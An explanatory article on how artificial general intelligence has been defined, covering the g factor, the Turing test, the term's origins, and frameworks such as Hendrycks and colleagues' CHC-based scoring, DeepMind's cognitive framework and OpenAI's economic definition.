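# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether human intelligence is the right reference

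## What general intelligence means and where the term AGI came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad rather than narrow ability. A chess engine is narrow because it only plays chess. An AGI could play chess and also draft a contract, learn an unfamiliar card game or work out why a car will not start. Researchers and companies disagree about how many such things an AGI must do, how well it must do them, and which people it should be compared with. The disagreement has some practical importance, because several AI companies have named AGI as their goal and in September 2026 there were public statements that it had already arrived.

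The word "general" in AGI draws on two older ideas. Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean a statistical pattern in people's test scores. The founders of AI research instead wanted a machine that could take on any problem a human mind can. People arguing about AGI often shift from one idea to the other.

### The g factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Results in classics had a correlation of 0.83 with those in French, 0.70 with mathematics and 0.63 with music, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost any set of mental tests. They call it the positive manifold, and *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a standard adult intelligence test, describes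 it as among the most replicated findings in psychology.

Spearman explained the pattern by splitting each test score into two parts:

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + s_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's score on test $i$, $g$ is that person's standing on a factor common to all the tests, called the g factor, and $s_i$ is the part of the score specific to test $i$. The test's loading, $\lambda_i$, is how strongly the test depends on $g$. If the model is right, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Classics had a loading of 0.96 and music 0.65, which predicts a correlation of 0.62, close to the 0.63 in the data. The g factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test.

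In later data, some tests correlated with each other more than a single factor could explain, so psychologists added factors for broad and narrow abilities. One of the resulting hierarchies, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, is the basis of a definition of AGI.

The cause of the g factor is still unknown. It is not an artifact of the choice of tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when the same large group takes two quite different test batteries, the two g factors correlate highly. But a single mental power is only one possible cause. Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, showed that the correlations between tests could arise if the mind had many small independent components and each test drew on an overlapping sample of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes a more recent alternative from van der Maas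 and colleagues, who borrowed equations that ecologists use for species that help one another grow. In this model, a child's vocabulary helps reasoning and reasoning helps vocabulary, so abilities that began separately become correlated across the population over the years. The population's test scores then have a g factor, even though nothing in any one person's mind corresponds to it.

Whichever explanation is right, the g factor describes differences between people. An ability that everyone had to the same degree would add nothing to the correlations, even if every task depended heavily on it. So nobody can infer from the g factor what one mind consists of, or say that some percentage of a person's thinking is g.

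Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures...*, had 101 young adults do nine speed and memory tasks on about 100 separate days each. They tested whether a person who did better than usual on one task on a given day also did better than usual on the others. The g factor was much less prominent within persons than between them, and the within-person pattern differed from one person to the next. Months of practice changed what some of the tasks measured, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Some gap is unsurprising, since genes, for instance, differ between people but do not change in one person from day to day.

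These correlations were found in people and may not hold for machines. An employer who learns that an applicant has passed the bar exam can reasonably guess that the applicant has many other abilities, since these abilities go together in people. Separate evidence is needed to show whether they also go together in an AI system. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a machine may be unable to do what a person with the same exam score could.

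### From the imitation game to narrow AI

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to pass as the human, and the machine succeeds if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. According to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), Turing reasoned that if people cannot tell the two apart, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Turing meant the test to be very general, with the interrogator free to bring up almost any subject.

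Others described the goal more directly. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) collects several early statements. John McCarthy's 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, which introduced the name "artificial intelligence", rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. In a 1958 speech, Herbert Simon predicted that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". According to Scientific American, Marvin Minsky expected in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", tell jokes and get into fights.

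None of this happened on schedule, and by the early 1970s it was clear that researchers had badly underestimated the problem. Funders began to press for useful applications. Over the following decades most of the field worked on one kind of problem at a time, such as recognising speech, recommending products or playing chess. This is called narrow AI, and it did well commercially. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) objects that much of the intelligence in a narrow system belongs to the programmer, who has worked out how to solve the problem, and that the machine has no general ability to adapt when the problem changes. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

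### Who coined "artificial general intelligence"

Some popular accounts misdate the term AGI. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* puts its coinage in the mid-20th century, which is when "artificial intelligence" was coined. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* credits Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss with coining it in 2002, which is closer but still too late.

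The earliest known use of the term AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud was writing about arms races, and worried that self-replicating factories and automated armies would leave rival states with hours or less to decide whether to strike first. The paper's definition of advanced AGI suits that worry because it covers systems that can replace humans in almost any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. The systems must also be at least as complex and fast as the human brain, and able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it. So the first definition on record already measured machines by the human work they could take over, although Gubrud expected them to be "only roughly anthropomorphic"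 and said they need not be conscious or modelled on the brain.

The paper seems to have had no influence on the term's later adoption. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities and wanted a better title than "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. According to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with "Artificial General Intelligence" in reply to an email asking friends for ideas. The editors preferred it to "strong AI", Ray Kurzweil's choice, partly because philosophers already used that phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. They also liked the echo of the g factor. Goertzel popularized the term among researchers through the book, a workshop in 2006 and an annual conference from 2008. He learned of Gubrud's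 paper only some years after choosing the term. The paper contains the earliest known use, but an earlier one may turn up, and Goertzel has asked readers to report any they find.

Goertzel has never thought the name was a good description. No real system will be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than others, and Goertzel treats generality as a matter of degree. Some colleagues disliked the term for another reason. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative", a way of sorting researchers into those doing serious work and everyone else. Bryson also points out that narrow projects such as game playing later helped advance the whole field. That is a fair criticism of dismissing narrow work, but it doesn't invalidate the distinction between narrow and general systems.

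### The Turing test after 2025

For most of this history, no machine could pass the Turing test. In March 2025, Jones and Bergen published the first solid evidence that a machine had passed it in the original three-party form. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked the one who seemed human. The machine was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

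GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played under two sets of instructions. One gave some background and told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The other added a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and never ends a sentence with a period. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
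|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Under Jones and Bergen's criterion, a machine passes if the share of interrogators who judge it to be the human is not significantly below 50 percent. A weakness of this criterion is that inattentive judges guessing at random would pass any machine. The study included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators usually recognized it as a machine, so they were not simply guessing. GPT-4.5 with the persona exceeded the criterion, since interrogators in both groups chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person.

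A Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), produced a similar result in a language and culture where its researchers had expected imitation to be harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for the judges.

This did not settle whether machines have general intelligence, partly because the result depended on the persona. The table shows that GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators twice as often with the persona as without it, though its abilities were the same. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness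 was human, and the persona instructions told the model that it lacked wide knowledge of the world. A very able machine could therefore fail by showing what it can do. Jones and Bergen argue against the idea that the models won by tricks alone, since the machine had to seem more human than an actual human to win each game. This is a good reply, but it defends only the models' skill at conversation, and five minutes of chat leave out nearly everything on Minsky's list.

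A less charitable reading is that people raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard observes that the 2025 result barely made the news and cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once machines have it. This is probably partly right, but doubts about the Turing test are much older than the machines that pass it. Critics were calling human judges too easy to fool as early as the 1960s.

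### Five choices in every definition

If a single test is not enough, a definition of AGI needs to specify what "general" covers. Anyone who defines AGI makes five choices, or leaves them vague: which tasks count, what level of success is enough, which people (if any) serve as the comparison group, whether to measure present performance or the ability to learn, and whether a body is needed as well as a mind.

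The level of intelligence a definition requires means little without the comparison group. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several definitions, one of which requires a system to be at least as intelligent as an average human. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described what people now call superintelligence as a machine that far surpasses "any man however clever". Both compare machines with humans, but they require very different levels of ability.

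A system can also perform well but learn poorly. It might do a thousand jobs well because its makers trained it on each one, yet be unable to do a new one. _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025) presents definitions based on human-level performance alongside those of the computer scientists François Chollet and Pei Wang. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of generalising and acquiring new skills, and Wang defines it as adaptation with limited resources.

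Early versions of the AGI goal included physical tasks such as making coffee or repairing a car, according to Science News. When robots lagged behind software, many people narrowed the goal to tasks a person can do at a computer, and then to the economically valuable ones. This made AGI easier to reach, though no one had argued that physical skill takes no intelligence.

These choices can lead to very different definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Marcus Hutter and Legg, who suggested the term AGI, informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", as quoted in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018).

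| Choice | OpenAI | Legg and Hutter |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Economically valuable work | Goals of any kind, in many environments |
| Level | Better than humans at most of it | No threshold, only more or less |
| Comparison group | "Humans", without saying which | None |
| Performance or learning | Performance | Success at goals, including any learning that success requires |
| Mind or body | Unstated, though much paid work is manual | Unstated; an environment may be physical or simulated |

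OpenAI's definition would count a system as an AGI if it did most paid work better than the people now doing it, even if it failed at nearly everything else. It would exclude a system that coped fairly well with thousands of unfamiliar environments but had no skill that anyone would pay for, though Legg and Hutter's definition could easily rank that system higher. Legg and Hutter's definition measures intelligence but sets no threshold for AGI, so someone has to add one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* uses humans as the comparison when it describes a "super-human AGI" in Legg and Hutter's terms, as a system that would achieve more goals than humans do in a wider range of environments.

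## Definition by the abilities of a human mind

One way to define "general" is to list the abilities of a human mind and require a machine to match each of them. The test is whether the machine can, for example, remember last week's conversation, follow a film, work out a rule nobody has explained and recognize when it does not know the answer, regardless of how much income it could earn.

The main argument for this approach is that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) states. Psychologists have spent more than a century separating human abilities and building tests for each, so a definition that borrows their work can be specific.

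Testing each ability separately is useful because a strength in one can hide a weakness in another. For example, a memory test could reveal that an AI system cannot remember a new fact from a user until the next day, even though it might do well in a difficult exam by drawing on the many facts it learned in training.

A shared list also makes predictions comparable. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) contrasts Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who put AGI about a decade away, with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thought "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026. Readers can't tell how much the two disagree unless both are predicting the same thing.

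### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and others at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. They rated a system's performance by the percentage of skilled adults it outperforms, and its generality by the range of tasks on which it outperforms them. A chess engine would rank very high for performance but very low for generality.

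Autonomy had separate levels. How independently a system acts depends partly on how people choose to use it, and a very able system might only answer questions. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes autonomy in its definition of AGI.

Morris and colleagues set out what a good suite of tests would need but did not build one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades several definitions by how well they could settle a dispute about AGI, marks their framework down for this. It gives the framework high marks for fixing the meaning of generality in advance and for being explicit about autonomy. It also points out a conflict of interest, because the framework would rank the systems of the company that produced it and has no provision for outside checks.

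### CHC theory and the well-educated adult

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published a set of tests for AGI, which they define as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who has helped develop CHC theory.

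This definition takes its list of abilities from CHC theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory's broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized knowledge (what a person has learned). The theory places dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction, associative memory and spatial scanning, below the broad ones, and g, or general intelligence, above them. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow this model, though some psychologists criticize it.

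Hendrycks and colleagues use the broad and narrow abilities but leave out g. They score each of ten broad abilities out of 10 percentage points, and a total of 100 percent is AGI. They do not test movement or touch, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

Some of the tests come almost unchanged from psychology. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker has to find the piece that completes a grid of patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote or obtained two private sets of these puzzles and give them to each system both as images and as verbal descriptions. In each form, a system earns one point for a result from the human median up to the 90th percentile and two points for a higher result. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by a hidden rule, learning only whether each choice was right, and the rule later changes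 without warning. A system earns one point if it makes fewer than 15 errors.

Tests of long-term memory needed more adaptation. A person who takes a delayed-recall test lives through the delay, but an AI system may start fresh each session. The tester therefore shows the system something new, such as a 3,000-word story or a phone number, and gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The tester then asks about the material in a new session, with web search and other external tools switched off.

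For many other abilities, Hendrycks and colleagues set pass marks on existing AI benchmarks. To earn the points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), a system must hallucinate on fewer than 5 percent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. A few tasks have no close human equivalent, such as generating images and short videos, which people cannot do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues defend the three points for this task as a measure of imagination, but including it departs from matching a human mind.

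The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks require competition-level algebra and a 90th-percentile result on Raven's matrices. Some of the knowledge points depend on top grades in Advanced Placement exams, which are university-level tests for American high-school students. A top grade often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or above. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 percent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area. That is more than a college degree implies, so many graduates would presumably fall short.

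People grade the systems by hand and may switch to better tests as they become available. This should help the definition last longer than a fixed benchmark, which companies can train their models to pass. It also means two careful graders could give the same system different scores.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each domain is worth 10 points.

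| Domain | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Everyday physics, science, history, popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a manual, writing an essay, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles, Raven's matrices, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
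| Working memory | Reordering a list, answering questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story or a user's preferences days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, avoiding hallucinations | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognizing objects, rotating shapes, generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
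| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a mouse pointer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Khoja and Hiscott write that the main improvements between the two models were support for images and sound, better mathematics and a much larger context window, the amount of material a model can process at once. GPT-4, as graded, could not process images or sound.

GPT-5's profile is very uneven, or jagged. It gets full marks for mathematics, including calculus, but zero for remembering anything from one session to the next. Users can partly make up for the missing memory by putting a whole project into the context window each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. They regard web search as a similar workaround for a model that cannot reliably recall what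 it learned in training.

Khoja, one of the 33 authors, and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. It has about half the points, but it may not be halfway through the work, because some points are much harder to gain than others. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to supply most of the missing points, but they think long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja estimated a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, Khoja kept these estimates and wrote that newer models had increased confidence in them.

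Those newer models have no official scores. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### How to combine ten scores

Suppose a system has perfect scores in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage. Its average is

$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90 \text{ percent.}$$

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero:

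$$\left(100^9 \times 0\right)^{1/10} = 0 \text{ percent.}$$

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the same case. They accept that such a system would have a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do, and that a score of 90 percent could mislead people. They advise reporting all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to replace the average. Averaging assumes that a strength in one domain can compensate for a weakness in another, and Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another too much for this. Reasoning, for instance, needs working memory. Fourati uses a family of means in which a number $p$ controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses:

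$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$ and $n$ is the number of domains. When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at $-1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. If $p$ keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati does not choose one value of $p$ and instead averages the results from $-1$ to 1:

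$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \mathrm{AGI}_p \, dp$$

Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of a full score so that they don't break the formula. The table shows the results in percent. The GPT-5 row uses an earlier version of the scores, which came to 58, and the last row applies the same method to the imaginary system with no long-term memory.

| System | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0$ | $p=-0.5$ | $p=-1$ | Combined |
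|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Perfect except for memory storage | 90 | 81 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 38 |

The combined score reveals the missing ability. Without the floor, a system with a zero in any ability would score zero wherever $p$ is negative, which is half the range, so its combined score could never exceed 50 percent.

However, some of the exact numbers mean little. GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0, because its score for memory storage is 0, and the table shows 16 only because of the floor. With a floor a million times smaller, it would show about 4. Strict means also depend on how finely someone divides the abilities. Fourati shows that GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 percent to about 5 percent if a geometric mean combines the five parts of that domain. The drop comes from a zero in card sorting, which counts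 for only a tenth of the domain. Merging card sorting with another kind of reasoning would remove the zero.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5's combined score of 24 percent is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7 percent is close to its 6 percent on another difficult benchmark. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests do not share a scale and two matches could easily be coincidence.

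How serious a missing ability is depends on what people want the system for, so no formula can measure it. A person with profound amnesia has much the same profile as the imaginary system and could not hold most jobs, but few people would rate that person's intelligence at 0 percent. The advice to publish all ten scores is sounder than either way of combining them.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

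In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) do not calculate a total score. They worked at Google DeepMind, and three of them, including Legg, had also worked on *Levels of AGI*. They argue that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

Their list of abilities draws on brain imaging, studies of patients and laboratory experiments. Eight of its ten faculties are basic:

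- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The last two faculties on the list, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several basic faculties. Unlike the list of Hendrycks and colleagues, this one does not treat mathematics and reading as separate faculties. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it too.

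The evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks for each faculty should vary in format and difficulty, in case a system is unusually good or bad at one format.

A large sample of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school, a less select group than the skilled adults in *Levels of AGI*.

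Finally, the testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness, and Burnell and colleagues say it is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on any faculty, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

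If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would beat the median on all of them ($0.5^{10} = 1/1024$). Human abilities are correlated, so the real share must be larger, but it would still be well below half. A system could therefore have a "significant weakness" by this standard and be no more uneven than an ordinary person.

Burnell and colleagues have not scored any real system, and the profiles in their paper are hypothetical. They think existing benchmarks are inadequate for scoring real systems, with large gaps in the coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

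Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that using humans as the model has limits. They think that some aspects of human cognition probably do not matter for machines, and that machines will probably have cognitive processes people lack. Some AI systems already perceive their surroundings by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Language models also take in text directly, whereas people have to see it, hear it or feel it as braille. Burnell and colleagues count text perception as an ability even though humans have no equivalent, and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

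The two frameworks differ most over memory. Hendrycks and colleagues follow research on people in dividing memory into working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval, and give these 30 of their 100 points. Burnell and colleagues say short-term and long-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain that may not apply to AI. They would test only how much a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately.

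This affects how testers treat tools. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools in their memory tests, so a system that kept good notes in a separate database would get no credit for them. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts work and because people will use the system as a whole. They admit that if a system may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the result shows how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

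Testing the whole system is clearly better for someone who wants to know what a product can do, but testing without tools is more useful to a researcher looking for the cause of a failure.

### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Both frameworks rely on what psychologists have learned from testing people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes how psychologists establish that a test works by giving it to a sample of the people it is meant for and checking that the results are consistent and that the test measures what it should. This evidence comes from people and may not apply to machines. A machine may have one ability but lack another that accompanies it in people, and a test may measure a different ability in a machine than in a person.

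Psychologists already have a way to check whether a test works alike in two groups, such as speakers of different languages. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes using human tests on AI, applies the idea to machines. Its example is personality, but the reasoning is the same for abilities. A simple model of the score on test item $i$ is

$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the trait that the test should measure, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item depends on it, $\tau_i$ is the item's baseline score in that group, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. If $\lambda_i$ and $\tau_i$ are the same for people and machines, the item works in the same way for both. This property is called measurement invariance. If $\tau_i$ differs, a person and a machine with equal ability will tend to get different scores. If $\lambda_i$ differs, the item is a better guide to the trait in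 one group than in the other. *Position* argues that nobody should read a machine's score as though it were a person's without testing for invariance first.

Researchers have found clear failures of invariance in personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews a study in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. The models' answers also did not group together the way human answers do. These failures do not show that ability tests fail too, because an ability test has right answers, while a personality questionnaire asks the test-taker to describe itself.

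Raven's matrices provide more direct evidence. Psychologists can use these visual puzzles to measure reasoning because most people see the patterns easily. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the same problems as text instead of pictures, and that they outperformed most people on the text version. The picture version was apparently measuring the models' visual perception as much as their reasoning. In a related case, an engineer enlarged the puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark without changing their logic, and the models did much worse.

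Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by giving the matrices in both forms, but GPT-5 lost 2 of the 4 points for induction, which count towards its reasoning score. Khoja and Hiscott think the remaining problem is probably perception. If so, the reasoning score is too low, and the model loses points for poor vision in two domains.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested whether abilities go together in machines by treating AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as the questions. The data covered 39 models up to December 2025, with many scores missing. Every pair of benchmarks with enough data was positively correlated. For the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, one common factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation, much more than g does in people.

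Part of this is due to progress, since newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still accounted for 77 percent. In an earlier study of 591 models, which Krakauer cites, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac put the figure at about 66 percent. They proposed calling what the models have in common "achievement" rather than "intelligence", because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little sign of fluid reasoning.

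Krakauer also reports that the common factor weakened. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. However, the later group contains four models, and Krakauer describes the results as provisional. The share also stayed above 90 percent throughout when models were added to the sample one by one. There is fairly good evidence for a general factor but little evidence that it has declined.

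A strong common factor does not rule out large gaps in ability. Krakauer's core benchmarks covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, but not memory across sessions. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, and adding a test that every model fails would not weaken the correlations among the other tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer the objection directly but briefly. They accept that reasoning tests, which strongly predict people's results on other mental tests, may not do so for AI. They therefore treat Raven's matrices as a measure of one kind of reasoning, not of overall intelligence. They also give all ten domains equal weight, because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. They recommend rewording questions and asking similar ones to check that a system has the ability and has not just learned the test. They consider a pass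 on a particular dataset generally necessary but not sufficient to show the ability.

This is a good answer to anyone who would estimate a machine's general ability from one test, but a less convincing defence of the ten domains, which themselves come from correlations between people's scores. For instance, long-term memory retrieval combines producing ideas quickly with avoiding false ones. GPT-5 earned 4 of the 6 points for the first and none of the 4 for the second. These look like two abilities in a machine, and making them separate domains with equal weights would change the total score.

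Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that their subject is human-level AI, so a list of human abilities is right however a machine organizes them. A system that scored 100 percent would match people on every ability listed. But any list is only a sample of what people can do, and as with the bar exam, a machine that succeeds on the sample may still lack abilities that no one thought to test.

Burnell and colleagues name this kind of validity as one of the main sources of uncertainty in any cognitive profile. They recommend using many varied tasks for each faculty and publishing the uncertainty with the scores. They also say researchers still need to find out how each faculty relates to real-world performance. That would mean scoring many AI systems on all ten faculties, giving the same systems real work, and checking whether the weaknesses in their profiles predict their failures at that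 work.

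## Definition by human work and economic value

Another approach is to define AGI by whether a machine can do people's jobs, without considering how a mind is organized. Gubrud's 1997 definition took this approach, and OpenAI's charter later gave it the best-known wording.

Work is a convenient standard because its results are easy to observe. People who pay for a job check the results and stop paying if they are bad. The jobs in a modern economy also draw on far more abilities than anyone has listed, so a machine that could do most of them would be less likely to have a weakness that testers hadn't thought to check. And many people care about AGI because they expect it to affect wages, tax revenue or military power. They need to know what machines will be able to do, and a profile of cognitive strengths and weaknesses is only indirect evidence of that.

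### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in a 2005 article in *AI Magazine*. Machines would pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Nilsson would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably.

In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compares the employment test with two others. The coffee test requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Goertzel's robot college student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree. MIRI considers the employment test the most demanding, which seems right, since a degree prepares a student for only a few kinds of work.

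The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so software alone could not do all of them. The fraction also gives a cleaner's job the same weight as a financial examiner's, regardless of pay.

Nilsson argued that human-level AI would make it possible to automate most paid work. But the fraction of jobs automated does not show whether AI has reached that level, because engineers could in principle automate most jobs with thousands of separate programs, each built for one job and useless at the rest. Nilsson knew this and urged researchers to build general-purpose systems that could learn any of the jobs, as a new employee does.

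### The wording of OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but each part of this definition leaves something unspecified.

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that only gives good advice. A program might read scans better than any radiologist but still need a doctor to order the scan, talk to the patient and decide on treatment. The charter does not specify how long a system must work without supervision, or how many of its decisions a person may check. This matters because most jobs consist of many tasks. A system that outperformed people at nine-tenths of the tasks in every job, but needed a person for the rest, could not do any job alone.

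"Outperform humans" is stricter than Nilsson's test, which requires only acceptable work. But it does not specify which humans, and a system can be better than a typical bookkeeper and worse than a good one. It also leaves out cost, so a system that did the accounts slightly better than an accountant would qualify even if it cost a hundred times as much and nobody bought it.

Whether a system outperforms people at "most economically valuable work" can depend on whether work is counted by value or by number of workers. In an economy with 40 office workers who earn $100,000 each and 60 manual workers who earn $40,000 each, a system might outperform all the office workers and none of the manual workers. The office workers earn $4 million of the total $6.4 million, so the system outperforms people at 62.5 percent of the work by value and qualifies as an AGI. By number of workers, the figure is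 40 percent, and the system does not qualify.

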